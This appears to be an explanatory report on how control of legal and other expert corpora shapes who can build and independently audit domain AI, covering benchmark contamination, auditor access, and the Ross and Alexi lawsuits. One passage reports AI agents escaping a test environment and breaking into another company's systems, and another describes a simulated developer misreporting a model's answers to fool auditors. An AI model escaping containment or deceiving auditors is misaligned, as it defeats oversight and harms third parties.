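# How control of specialised corpora shapes who can build trustworthy domain AI

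## What controlling a specialised corpus means, and what an auditor needs from one

Domain AI is software built or adapted for expert work in one field, such as a legal research assistant, a tool that searches earlier patents, or a model that warns hospital staff which patients are getting sicker. These systems depend on specialised corpora, large and organised collections of court decisions, journal articles, patents, patient records or other expert material. The open web is a poor substitute because most patient records never reach it, and court decisions copied onto websites often don't show that a later court overruled them.

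A gatekeeper is an organisation that can decide who may read, copy or compute on a specialised corpus. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, and LexisNexis have long dominated US legal research. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI tools that both companies sell, calls this a "virtual duopoly". LexisNexis is a sister company of the scientific publisher Elsevier. In other fields the gatekeepers are patent offices, health services and the firms that supply hospitals with record software. Gatekeepers control who can train a model on the material and who can find out whether the model works.

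### Documents, annotations and outcomes

The simplest thing to control is the raw document: the text of a ruling, an article, a patent or a doctor's note.

Editorial annotations are the summaries, classifications and links that a publisher adds to raw documents. In law they include headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors attach to a decision, which were the subject of the lawsuit Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Westlaw's AI research tool searches cases and statutes along with headnotes, Key Numbers that sort decisions by subject, and KeyCite markers that warn when a decision may no longer be good law. Anyone may copy a US court's opinion, but Westlaw produces the KeyCite markers itself.

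Evidence of real outcomes is a record of what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient whom a model rated low-risk fell ill, or whether a court later struck down a patent. This is the hardest of the three to replace. A rival publisher can hire lawyers to write its own case summaries, at great expense, but nobody can reconstruct what happened to a hospital's patients last year without that hospital's records. A model's predictions can be tested only against what actually happened.

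### Four means of control

Copyright lets a holder sue people who copy protected text without permission. The New York Times did this at the end of 2023, when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles. The usual defence in the United States is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* tells courts to consider four factors:

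1. Courts look at the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
2. They look at the nature of the copied work, and generally protect imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing.
3. They look at how much the copier took, and how important that portion was to the whole work.
4. They look at the effect of the copying on the work's potential market or value.

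The congressional report that accompanied the 1976 Copyright Act said that no general definition of fair use was possible, that each case had to be decided on its own facts, and that commercial use was not decisive. A developer therefore cannot be sure before training whether a court will find the use fair. That uncertainty favours firms that can afford either a licence or a long lawsuit.

A contract can restrict what subscribers do with a text, even if nobody owns the copyright. *Large Language Publishing*, Pooley's critical 2024 essay on the academic publishing industry, reports that LexisNexis emailed its customers in 2023 to remind them that they may not feed its content to large language models. Elsevier likewise forbids training on its content and data.

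Privacy law limits who may see personal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, lists privacy law and trade secrecy among the legal limits on what a company can show an auditor. A hospital cannot simply publish its patients' histories for researchers to test a model on. The common workaround is to use de-identified records, which have names and other identifying details removed. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, pools such records in a collection called Cosmos and trains its own medical model on it. Privacy law exists to protect patients, but in practice it often lets the holder of the records decide who gets access.

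Control through technical access or secrecy does not depend on the courts. Pooley notes that publishers keep a large share of scholarship behind paywalls, where automated collection tools mostly cannot reach it. AI developers also disclose little about their training data, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that they have become more restrictive about their data as competition has grown.

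The four can combine. A legal publisher can hold copyright in its headnotes, impose contract terms on users of the decisions they summarise, and require a login for both. A challenger who defeats the copyright claim may still be unable to get access to the material.

### Training, retrieval and testing

A developer can use a corpus to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) on the data. Without the corpus, the developer gets a model with limited coverage of the field. A developer who loses access after training can keep using the model, unless the licence requires its deletion, but the model won't reflect anything added to the corpus since the last training run.

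In retrieval-augmented generation, by contrast, a system first searches a database for documents relevant to the user's question, then passes them to a language model, which writes its answer from the question and the documents. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. A model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure case, while a retrieval system can look the case up.

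Such a product needs the corpus every day it runs, so whoever controls the corpus can cripple it overnight by withdrawing access. The breadth of the corpus matters too. In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues put the same 202 legal questions to two Thomson Reuters tools. The Westlaw tool, which searched cases, statutes and regulations, gave incomplete answers to 25% of them, meaning that it refused, missed the question or cited no source. Ask Practical Law AI, which drew only on guidance from the company's own editors, did so for 62%.

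Testers use the corpus as an answer key, comparing the system's output with the decision, the article or the patient's later history. Losing access to the corpus doesn't damage the product, which continues to sell, but it makes the error rate harder to find for people who want to know it.

A fair test also needs a held-out test set, which is a group of questions or records kept out of the model's training. Contamination is the presence of test material in training data, and it inflates scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions as contamination, as well as exact copies. Test material gets in when developers collect test files from the web, or blog posts and teaching notes that work through the answers. It also gets in through practice questions that resemble the test, and some developers add test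 items on purpose to raise a score.

### Contamination in numbers

Suppose a legal benchmark has 200 questions. Model A memorised the answers to 50 of them from its training data and can answer 60% of questions that are new to it. It therefore answers 140 correctly (the 50 it memorised and 90 of the other 150) and scores 70%. Model B saw none of the questions and scores 65%. A law firm that relies on these scores would buy Model A, although Model B is better at answering new questions. An auditor with a list of Model A's training material could drop the 50 leaked questions and correct its score to 60%. Without the list, nobody outside the company would have grounds to question the 70%.

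*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 newly written groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the private facts for a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain survived when Singh reworded the tasks, which shows that rewording a leaked question does not remove the effect of the leak. The sizes of the gains do not carry over directly to real benchmarks, because models without the secret could only guess, at about 25%, and the training data contained each secret 64 times, with 32 copies in each of two formats.

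In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed the figures in both the cases and the tax rules of a published set of US tax problems. On the problems that required calculation, GPT-5.2 fell from 96% to 70%, while GPT-4.1, an older model, rose from 80% to 84%. They also estimated contamination at 67% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and 31% to 37% for GPT-4.1, by testing how often each model could pick out a problem's original wording from a set of close rewordings. They caution that the correlation between contamination and the drop in scores does not prove cause. Another possible explanation is that the false statements in the new problems are harder to reject, because they miss the correct tax by only 1 to 5 percent. But when GPT-5.2 only translated each case into a formal program and left the calculation to a logic engine, its score fell only from 96% to 93%.

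### Trustworthy, in terms that someone can check

"Trustworthy" is a word that vendors like, so it needs conditions that an outsider can verify. A domain AI system counts as trustworthy here if all of these hold:

- Someone independent of the maker has measured its error rates.
- A user can trace its claims to their sources.
- Its performance is known for the people it will serve.
- Its failures get reported.

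For systems that write text, the error to count is hallucination, meaning an answer that states something false or cites a source that does not support the claim. The definition includes unsupported claims because a false answer can cite a real source. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool named a real case by another judge, so a vendor that counts only invented citations would record no error.

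Finding out how well a model works for the people it serves requires external validation, which means testing it on data from a place or population other than the one it was built on. A model that works in the hospital that trained it may do badly in one with older patients or different laboratory practices.

### What an auditor needs

In an audit, someone other than a system's maker examines it against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues want audits of the companies that build the most capable general models, but not of firms that only build products on top of those models. They say an audit of a product firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. For example, Westlaw's tool appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, so an outside auditor would have needed the cooperation of two companies.

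1. Permission to query the system, many times and on the auditor's own terms. Brundage and colleagues set automated access with generous limits as the minimum.
2. The reference corpus, meaning the documents or outcomes against which to mark the answers.
3. Provenance, a record of where the data came from and on what terms the developer obtained it. It is what let the auditor in the example above discard the 50 leaked questions.
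4. A held-out test set that the vendor has not seen. This is harder than it sounds, because where the vendor's own interface is the only way to reach a tool, every test question goes to the vendor. Magesh and colleagues point out that a vendor could then fix those particular errors and leave the general fault in place.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different resources. When they estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own software was reasonably large. Seeing the model's internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. An auditor who saw only final answers did no better than chance, however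 many queries it made. Both results come from small models trained on artificial data, so the numbers should not be applied to a hospital. It is still plausible that many queries can reveal a group disparity if the vendor is honest, but that catching a dishonest vendor requires access to the model's internal workings.

### Two hypotheses

Concentrated control may help, because a gatekeeper can clean and correct its data and can be identified and contacted when something goes wrong. Pooley describes publishers making a similar argument, that peer-reviewed text will cure hallucination because it keeps out poor-quality material. Early evidence counts against the strong form of this claim. More than 650 qualified lawyers created and curated the material behind Ask Practical Law AI, but the tool gave false or misleading answers to over one in six questions.

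The case for private test sets is stronger. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a programming test whose problems came from open-source code. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem text from memory. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) observes that such contamination shortens a test's useful life. A gatekeeper with a steady supply of unpublished records can keep making new tests.

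Concentrated control may also hinder outside scrutiny, because one firm can own the data, the product and the means of checking it. Elsevier sells Scopus AI, which answers researchers' questions from Elsevier's own database of abstracts. Brundage and colleagues call the general problem companies "checking their own homework". A recent incident outside the expert fields illustrates outside scrutiny on a company's terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public.

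If controlling a corpus helps a company build trustworthy AI, products built on closed corpora should make fewer errors when outsiders test them, and their owners should have little reason to prevent testing. If control hinders trustworthy AI, independent results should be scarce where the company that controls the corpus also sells the product, and they should tend to be worse than the company's own figures. Both effects can occur in one company, if its editors improve the data and its lawyers block outside testing.

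## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: copyright in summaries of the law

Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train a search engine on Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained on material that a contractor had made from Westlaw's headnotes, and Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeal court on whether AI training can be fair use.

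Ross closed more than two years before a judge first ruled on its fair use defence. The company announced in December 2020 that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money, and its platform went offline on 31 January 2021 (Ambrogi, 2026, *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*).

### Headnotes and Key Numbers

The young United States had few official publishers of court decisions, so private firms printed them. One of those firms, West Publishing, is now part of Thomson Reuters, whose editors write the headnotes on Westlaw. The appeal ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes the editors' instructions, which include keeping each headnote to 800 characters where possible. Editors generally follow the court's wording, but the headnote has to make sense to a reader who has not seen the opinion. Each headnote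 appears above the opinion on Westlaw and links to the passage it came from.

Under the Key Number System, editors file headnotes by numbered topic, so a lawyer who finds one useful case can look up others on the same point.

A headnote pairs a short statement of a legal point with the passage where a court made it, so for someone building a search engine it is much like a question with the right answer attached. Thomson Reuters has itself used its headnotes to train a Westlaw search function called WestSearch Plus.

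### How a headnote became training data

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Their product took a question in ordinary English and returned passages from court opinions. It wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative AI. Ross had a bank of about ten million opinions to search, but a pile of opinions does not teach a program which passage answers which question. For that it needed examples, and it got them like this:

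1. Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to write training memos. LegalEase shared the work with a subcontractor, Morae Global.
2. A drafter took a Westlaw headnote and turned it into a legal question. The 2025 ruling of the District of Delaware, the trial court, notes that LegalEase gave drafters a guide to doing this, and that the guide told them not to just copy and paste headnotes into the questions.
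3. The drafter added four to six passages from court opinions and graded each one. A "great" passage answered the question completely, a "good" one mostly, a "topical" one somewhat, and an "irrelevant" one not at all. Every memo needed at least one of each.
4. LegalEase delivered about 25,000 memos, which works out at between 100,000 and 150,000 graded passages.
5. Ross had the memos in machine-readable form and used them to train its program to recognise the patterns that mark a responsive passage.

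An invented headnote might read, "A landlord who once accepts late rent keeps the right to evict for later missed payments." The drafter might ask whether a landlord who once accepts late rent loses the right to evict for later missed payments. In the "great" passage, a court would decide exactly that question. A "good" passage might deal with a landlord who accepted late rent many times, a "topical" one with late fees, and an "irrelevant" one with a boundary dispute.

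The drafters usually did not have to search for the great passage, because it was most often the one that Westlaw already linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got the wording of the questions, and much of the matching of questions to passages, from Westlaw's editors. The finding of infringement concerned the wording.

### Free opinions, protected summaries

Nobody owns the copyright in a US court opinion. Congress excluded the work of federal employees from copyright, and the Supreme Court has long held that judges cannot own what they write as judges. Thomson Reuters' copyright registration disclaims the opinions. Ross could therefore store, search and display ten million of them without permission.

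A well-kept collection of court decisions still costs money. In 2017 Ross licensed one from Casemaker, a smaller legal research company, for $900,000 up front and $50,000 a year for updates, which a start-up can afford. Paying lawyers to write and grade tens of thousands of questions from scratch is a further expense, and Westlaw's headnotes made that job much easier.

Private employees write headnotes, so copyright can protect them if they are original, which in US law means that the writer did not copy them and used at least a little creativity. Ross argued that headnotes fail this test because they often repeat the opinion almost word for word. Law360 reported that, in Ross's view, the trial judge had ruled that a sentence is free to copy inside an opinion but protected once an editor lifts it out. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, had compared the editor to a sculptor, who does creative work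 by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble that belongs to nobody. The Third Circuit agreed with the result and held that the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark".

Ross also relied on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Without merger, if a rule of law could be stated accurately in only two or three ways, whoever wrote those down first would own the rule. Dave Hansen argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Authors Alliance, which published the piece, is a non-profit that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely.

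Judge Bibas's method of identifying the copying weakens this objection somewhat. An expert for Ross had picked out 2,830 headnotes where the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. Judge Bibas compared the three texts for each one. For 2,243 of them, or 79%, he found the question so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In those cases the editor had worded the point differently from the opinion, which suggests that the idea had not merged with a single form of words. Where a headnote simply repeats the opinion, nobody can tell from the text which one a drafter copied. The objection remains strong for those headnotes, and a later developer will not know in advance whether a given headnote is one of them.

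The 2,243 headnotes correspond to about 9% of the memos. The rest of the case has not been decided.

### Judge Bibas reverses himself

Judge Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit and heard the case in Delaware as a visiting trial judge. In 2023 he mostly declined to decide it without a jury. On 11 February 2025 he did decide it, granting Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial on points that no reasonable jury could see differently. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* puts the earlier refusal down to disputed facts. The 2025 ruling went through the four fair use factors, and they split evenly:

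1. **Purpose and character, for Thomson Reuters.** Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a product that competed with Westlaw. The use was not transformative, meaning that it did not serve a new purpose or give the work a new character.
2. **Nature of the work, for Ross.** Headnotes have some creativity, but far less than a novel.
3. **Amount taken, for Ross.** Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that what counted was how much of the work reached the public. Ross's users saw passages from opinions and never a headnote.
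4. **Effect on the market, for Thomson Reuters.** Judge Bibas called this the most important factor.

Judge Bibas reversed himself mostly because he changed his mind on two points. One concerned older cases, cited by Ross, in which courts let software companies copy a rival's code as a step towards writing compatible programs. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that he now distinguished those cases because the copying in them had been necessary for the innovation and Ross's was not. Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions straight from the opinions.

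The judge also decided the market question himself, having earlier left it to a jury. Ross had not produced enough evidence that its product was no substitute for Westlaw, or that no market for licensing training data could arise. A defendant has to prove fair use, so gaps in the evidence counted against Ross.

The judge was still uncertain when he allowed an appeal before trial, calling both originality and fair use "hard under existing precedent" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal*, 2026).

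### The appeal

Ross went into the hearing on 11 June 2026 with a new precedent, the Third Circuit's 7 April ruling in ASTM v. UpCodes. ASTM writes and owns the copyright in technical standards for buildings, some of which governments adopt as law. UpCodes posts the adopted versions online for free, sorted by jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* reports that ASTM asked for an order to take them down while the case went on, and lost in both the trial court and the Third Circuit because UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence.

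Ross's lawyer opened with that case and asked the judges to "summarily reverse", according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). He could argue that if copying whole standards word for word was probably fair, so was copying headnotes that no customer would ever see. Five law professors had also filed a brief arguing that training is fair use. One of them, Tushnet, posted it on her blog in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (2025).

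Ross had a weaker argument than UpCodes because people have to be able to read an adopted building standard, which is the law, whereas a headnote is an editor's account of an opinion that anyone can read instead. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* adds that ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, while Thomson Reuters looked better placed to show concrete harm. At the hearing, Ross's side conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user.

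Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel found Ross's use only minimally transformative because its purpose was essentially the same as Westlaw's, according to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026). The evidence for this came largely from Ross. It had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms had switched. The panel also accepted that a market is developing for licensing headnotes as AI training data.

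Ross lost even though it had arguments on the other two fair use factors. Headnotes are fairly dry writing, and Ross told the court that it had used about 25,000 of some 28 million, less than 0.1%. On appeal, it did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for them. It also did not argue in its briefs that the Key Number System is unoriginal, so the panel did not address that point.

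### Is the licensing argument circular?

Thomson Reuters does not license its headnotes for AI training, so the claim that Ross harmed a market for such licences is odd, and critics call it circular. The alleged harm is a lost licence fee, but an owner can charge that fee only if the copying needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. If a lost fee always counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would weigh against every copier, including a reviewer who quotes a few lines.

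Thomson Reuters' side gave the appeal judges two kinds of answer. The first was that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw, and that the relevant market was legal research platforms, since nobody buys headnotes individually. This kind of harm does not depend on licence fees, so the circularity objection does not apply. The second was that Ross had also harmed the market for training material and inhibited the licensing of Westlaw's content.

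US courts usually limit the circularity by counting only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, a test from a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles. This test protects reviewers because nobody sells licences for hostile reviews. But publishers do sell licences for AI training, and Ross's request for a licence, followed by its payment to LegalEase for memos after the refusal, was evidence of demand. An owner who refuses to license one competitor may still license others later.

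This test does little to help the next start-up, though. Each AI company that buys a licence to avoid a lawsuit adds to the evidence that a market exists, which makes it harder for others to defend unlicensed copying. The burden of proof adds to the difficulty, since Ross had to show that no market could develop for a product that its rival controlled and would not sell.

The substitution argument is sounder, but it doesn't show that the copying won Ross its customers. Ross never showed law firms the copied headnotes, so they did not switch in order to read them. They presumably liked its search results or its price, and an engine trained on questions written by Ross's own lawyers might have won them over just as well. The copying gave Ross a cheaper and quicker start. The real disagreement is whether that should count as harm to Westlaw under the fourth factor, and the panel sided with Thomson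 Reuters because the two companies were competing for the same customers.

### How far the ruling reaches

LawFuel reports that a footnote in the ruling distinguishes Ross's tool from the generative models at issue in cases against Anthropic and OpenAI. The ruling binds only courts within the Third Circuit. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the case differed from those suits because Ross's tool was not generative, the summaries showed relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with their owner.

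Copyright owners nevertheless see something useful in the ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for them, gives its view in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

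The argument about a developing licence market should carry over to generative AI more easily than the argument about purpose, because it does not depend on whether a model writes new text. A novelist or a newspaper could make it too. The argument about purpose carries over badly because a general chatbot is not a rival edition of the books it trained on. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a federal judge in California had already found training a chatbot on lawfully bought books to be fair use.

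Companies building domain AI are more like Ross than like chatbot developers. A start-up that trains a legal assistant on a publisher's case summaries would usually sell it to the publisher's subscribers, and so would a start-up that trains a medical assistant on clinical summaries. Thomson Reuters has built its own model, called Thomson, which LawFuel says has so far drawn on less than 10% of the company's content. A rival can still build a legal research tool, but copyright in the headnotes means it has to pay lawyers to redo work that Westlaw's editors have already done.

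People who only want to test a legal AI are in a better position. They can use court opinions as a free answer key. A university researcher who copied some headnotes to mark Westlaw's answers would not be selling a competing product, and competition was central to the ruling. But the panel did not have to decide such a case, and Westlaw's subscription terms would apply regardless of copyright.

The effect on provenance is harder to predict. LawFuel advises any vendor whose training data drew on Westlaw-derived material to reread its provenance files. A vendor that expects to defend itself in court has good reason to keep those files in order, but less reason to publish them. The trial judge could find copying because the memos were available to compare with the headnotes line by line, and a developer that published its training data would let every potential plaintiff make the same kind of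 comparison. Auditors need the same records to check for leaked test questions.

### Casetext, a second hearing and Ross's return

Two days after the ruling, on 1 October 2026, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action against Thomson Reuters over its purchase of Casetext, a legal research company. Casetext launched a generative AI assistant, CoCounsel, in March 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought the company later that year for $650 million. The law firm alleges that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own at the time, and calls the deal a "killer acquisition", meaning a purchase made to get rid of a competitor. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* summarises the claim as buying the research tool and then shutting down the platform.

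These are allegations, and Thomson Reuters can point out that it kept CoCounsel and sells it under that name. The suit is compatible with the copyright ruling, because a company can be entitled to stop a rival from copying its headnotes and still break antitrust law by buying one that did not need to copy them. The Casetext case may matter more to anyone hoping to compete with Westlaw. After Ross, the safe course is to build without Westlaw's annotations, but customers gain little from that if Thomson Reuters buys the companies that manage it.

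On 7 October, Ross told the Third Circuit that it would seek rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of a panel of three, and asked for more time to prepare. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that Ross wanted a deadline of 3 November and that Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension. Ross has since argued to the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Courts of appeals rarely grant such requests.

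Ross also wants to reopen. In June 2026 its co-founder Andrew Arruda wrote to Clio, a legal technology company, asking to resume the feed of new court decisions that Ross had licensed from Casemaker in 2017. Clio had acquired Casemaker's data through a string of mergers. Clio refused, and on 22 October it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it has no further obligations to Ross.

The dispute is over a short exchange of emails. In February 2021, just after Ross shut down, an executive at Fastcase, which had merged with Casemaker, suggested pausing invoices. Arruda agreed that things were "on pause for now". Ross says this paused the whole agreement, which has renewed itself every three years and runs until 2029. Clio says the emails covered only invoices, Ross had stopped paying by mid-2020, and more than five years of silence ended the deal. Ambrogi stresses that Clio is not challenging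 whatever rights Ross retains in the decisions it already received. But a legal search engine that stops at January 2021 would miss every later decision that overruled an earlier one. Ross needs the feed to sell a product lawyers can rely on, even though nobody holds copyright in the opinions it carries.

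## Fastcase v. Alexi: contract control over court decisions that nobody owns

In December 2021, Alexi, a Toronto company that sells AI-written legal research memos, made a deal with Fastcase, a cheaper rival of Westlaw and LexisNexis, that was much like Ross's. Four years later Fastcase stopped supplying data, sued Alexi and asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to order the destruction of models Alexi had built with the data.

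Fastcase alleges breach of contract, theft of trade secrets and trademark misuse, but not copyright infringement. Alexi (2026) says in its answer and counterclaims that it received only the raw text of US cases, without Fastcase's headnotes or annotations. If so, Alexi has a stronger copyright position than Ross, which lost over headnotes. But Alexi had also promised to use its copy only in certain ways, and although it lists fair use among its defences, fair use does not normally excuse a breach of contract.

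ABA Journal's *Copyright Law* reports that Fastcase once sued Lawriter, the company behind Casemaker, after a warning letter about Fastcase's use of administrative rules. Fastcase's chief executive, Ed Walters, wanted a ruling that "private companies can't own public law", but the judge found that the court had no jurisdiction. That position is compatible with Fastcase's present one, because it now claims to own its compilation of court decisions, not the decisions themselves. Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025) describes decades of tagging, structuring and standardising court texts. Alexi disputes how much of that work it received, saying its own engineers had to remove duplicates from the raw text and recode it.

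### The licence

Alexi says it also approached Westlaw and LexisNexis, and both declined to let its software search their databases. Fastcase first offered to sell Alexi its database outright. Alexi was a start-up on a small budget, so it instead took a licence with daily updates, which its lawyers later said cost nearly a quarter of a million dollars a year.

The agreement itself is under seal, but both sides quote from it:

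- Section 1.7 limits Alexi to "internal research purposes". It rules out commercial use and any use that competes with Fastcase.
- Section 2.2 forbids Alexi to sell, license, publish, copy or otherwise distribute any part of the data.
- Section 5.2 allows termination for a material breach, after 30 days' written notice and a chance to put things right.
- Section 12.3 gives any company that buys Alexi the option to buy Fastcase's whole archive of cases, with no restrictions, at a fixed price. The public filings black out the price.
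- Section 12.1 keeps the limits on use, and the buyer's option, in force after the agreement ends.

LawSites, the legal technology blog of Bob Ambrogi, sets out how each side reads the terms in its court papers.

| Term | Fastcase's reading | Alexi's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Alexi's staff may use the data to prepare memos. When customers question a chat tool directly, they are doing the research, even if Alexi's software runs the search. | Alexi's software does the research inside Alexi's systems. The agreement does not require a human researcher, and customers never query the database. |
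| No commercial use | A paid research platform is a commercial use. | Fastcase knew that Alexi sold memos for profit, so the ban can only mean reselling the data. |
| No competing use | Both companies sell legal research. | Alexi sells written analysis, and Fastcase sells a searchable library. |
| No copying or distribution | Alexi kept millions of cases in its own repository and showed customers full opinions through links that they could share. | Nobody can use a data feed without storing it. The opinions are public, and a Fastcase executive allowed Alexi to display them. |
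| Notice and cure | The breach letter identified the conduct, and Fastcase waited 30 days. | The letter was too vague to act on, because it named no feature that Alexi should change. |

A literal ban on commercial use would have prohibited Alexi's business from the day it signed. By Fastcase's own account, Alexi was selling memos in 2021 for about $225 to $300 each, and the agreement licensed the data for its "legal memos". The ban must therefore mean something narrower. Fastcase has to distinguish a memo that a lawyer checked from one that software wrote alone, but the quoted terms do not make that distinction.

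Alexi's position is legally weaker on the display of cases. During the 2021 negotiations, Fastcase wrote that its content could not appear in a "traditional legal research product like Fastcase", and Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, replied that the restrictions suited him perfectly. In a 2024 demonstration, an Alexi executive clicked on a cited case and its full text appeared inside Alexi's product. Alexi says a Fastcase executive approved this. If so, the issue may depend on what that executive agreed to and whether they had the authority to agree to it.

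The competition clause poses difficulties for both companies. Doble wrote online in March 2024 that Alexi was "increasingly a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers", which helps Fastcase. But Fastcase had merged in 2023 with vLex, an international legal database company, and in October 2023 vLex launched Vincent AI, an assistant that also writes research memos. Alexi admits competing with vLex in some products and points out that vLex never signed the agreement. Some of the competition therefore arose because vLex moved into Alexi's business. A ban on competing use can expand in this way without any change to its wording, since each new product or parent company on the data owner's side may prohibit another of the customer's products.

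### Clio and the option on the archive

Clio, which sells software for running law firms, announced on 30 June 2025 that it would buy vLex, and Fastcase with it, for $1 billion. Alexi says Clio spent the next five months trying to get rid of the archive option.

According to Alexi, Walters wrote to Doble on the day of the announcement that the data deliveries should not change. Clio's lawyers then found the option while checking vLex's contracts before the purchase closed. On 20 October Walters, by then a vLex executive, asked Alexi to give up the option for nothing. When Doble asked what would happen if he refused, Walters said there "would be trouble". Alexi refused, and on 27 October vLex sent a notice of material breach.

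Clio completed the purchase on 10 November. Fastcase sued on 26 November and stopped the daily updates on 3 December. Alexi says that customers then left, and that takeover talks collapsed with a buyer whose board had already approved a letter of intent. It also alleges that Walters told possible buyers they would not get Fastcase's data, although Fastcase now accepts that the option survives termination.

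Fastcase, vLex and Clio deny this theory. They argue that a company may end a contract over a real breach even if it has other business reasons for ending it. When the suit began, a Clio spokesperson told LawSites that the company follows established processes to make sure others use its licensed data properly. Doble called the dispute a "huge misunderstanding".

The seven days between the request and the breach notice are good evidence of motive, but they do little to show whether Alexi broke the agreement. What Fastcase and vLex knew beforehand matters more for that question. Alexi says a senior vLex executive took out a trial subscription in June 2023 and ordered an automated memo. The same year, Fastcase and vLex gave Doble an award for an AI tool trained on more than 30 million pairs of legal questions and answers. That award is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agreement plainly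 forbade training on case law, though it is a weaker defence of the later chat platform.

The option was valuable to Clio's rivals. After the purchase, Clio's finance chief said, "There's really three datasets like this on the planet", meaning Clio's, Thomson Reuters' and LexisNexis's, and predicted that competitors would find it increasingly hard to compete. A buyer of Alexi could have used the option to acquire one of the three for a fixed sum. Alexi's counterclaims include antitrust claims on this ground.

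Alexi asked for an emergency order restoring the updates. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that Judge Richard Leon refused because the harm Alexi claimed was "primarily economic". Courts reserve emergency orders for harm that money cannot repair later. But without the updates, Alexi's product could lose much of its value long before a court decided who had broken the contract.

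Both sides asked Judge Leon to decide the contract dispute without a trial, and he scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026. As of early December 2026, he appears not to have ruled. A decision on the contract would still leave the trade secret, trademark and antitrust claims undecided.

### The demand to destroy the models

Fastcase has asked the court to order Alexi to destroy all copies of Fastcase's data and everything derived from them, including embeddings, model weights (a model's parameters) and training datasets, and to certify that it has done so. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, which let a program find text on the same point even when the wording differs. Fastcase also wants a permanent ban on selling any product or output derived even partly from its data.

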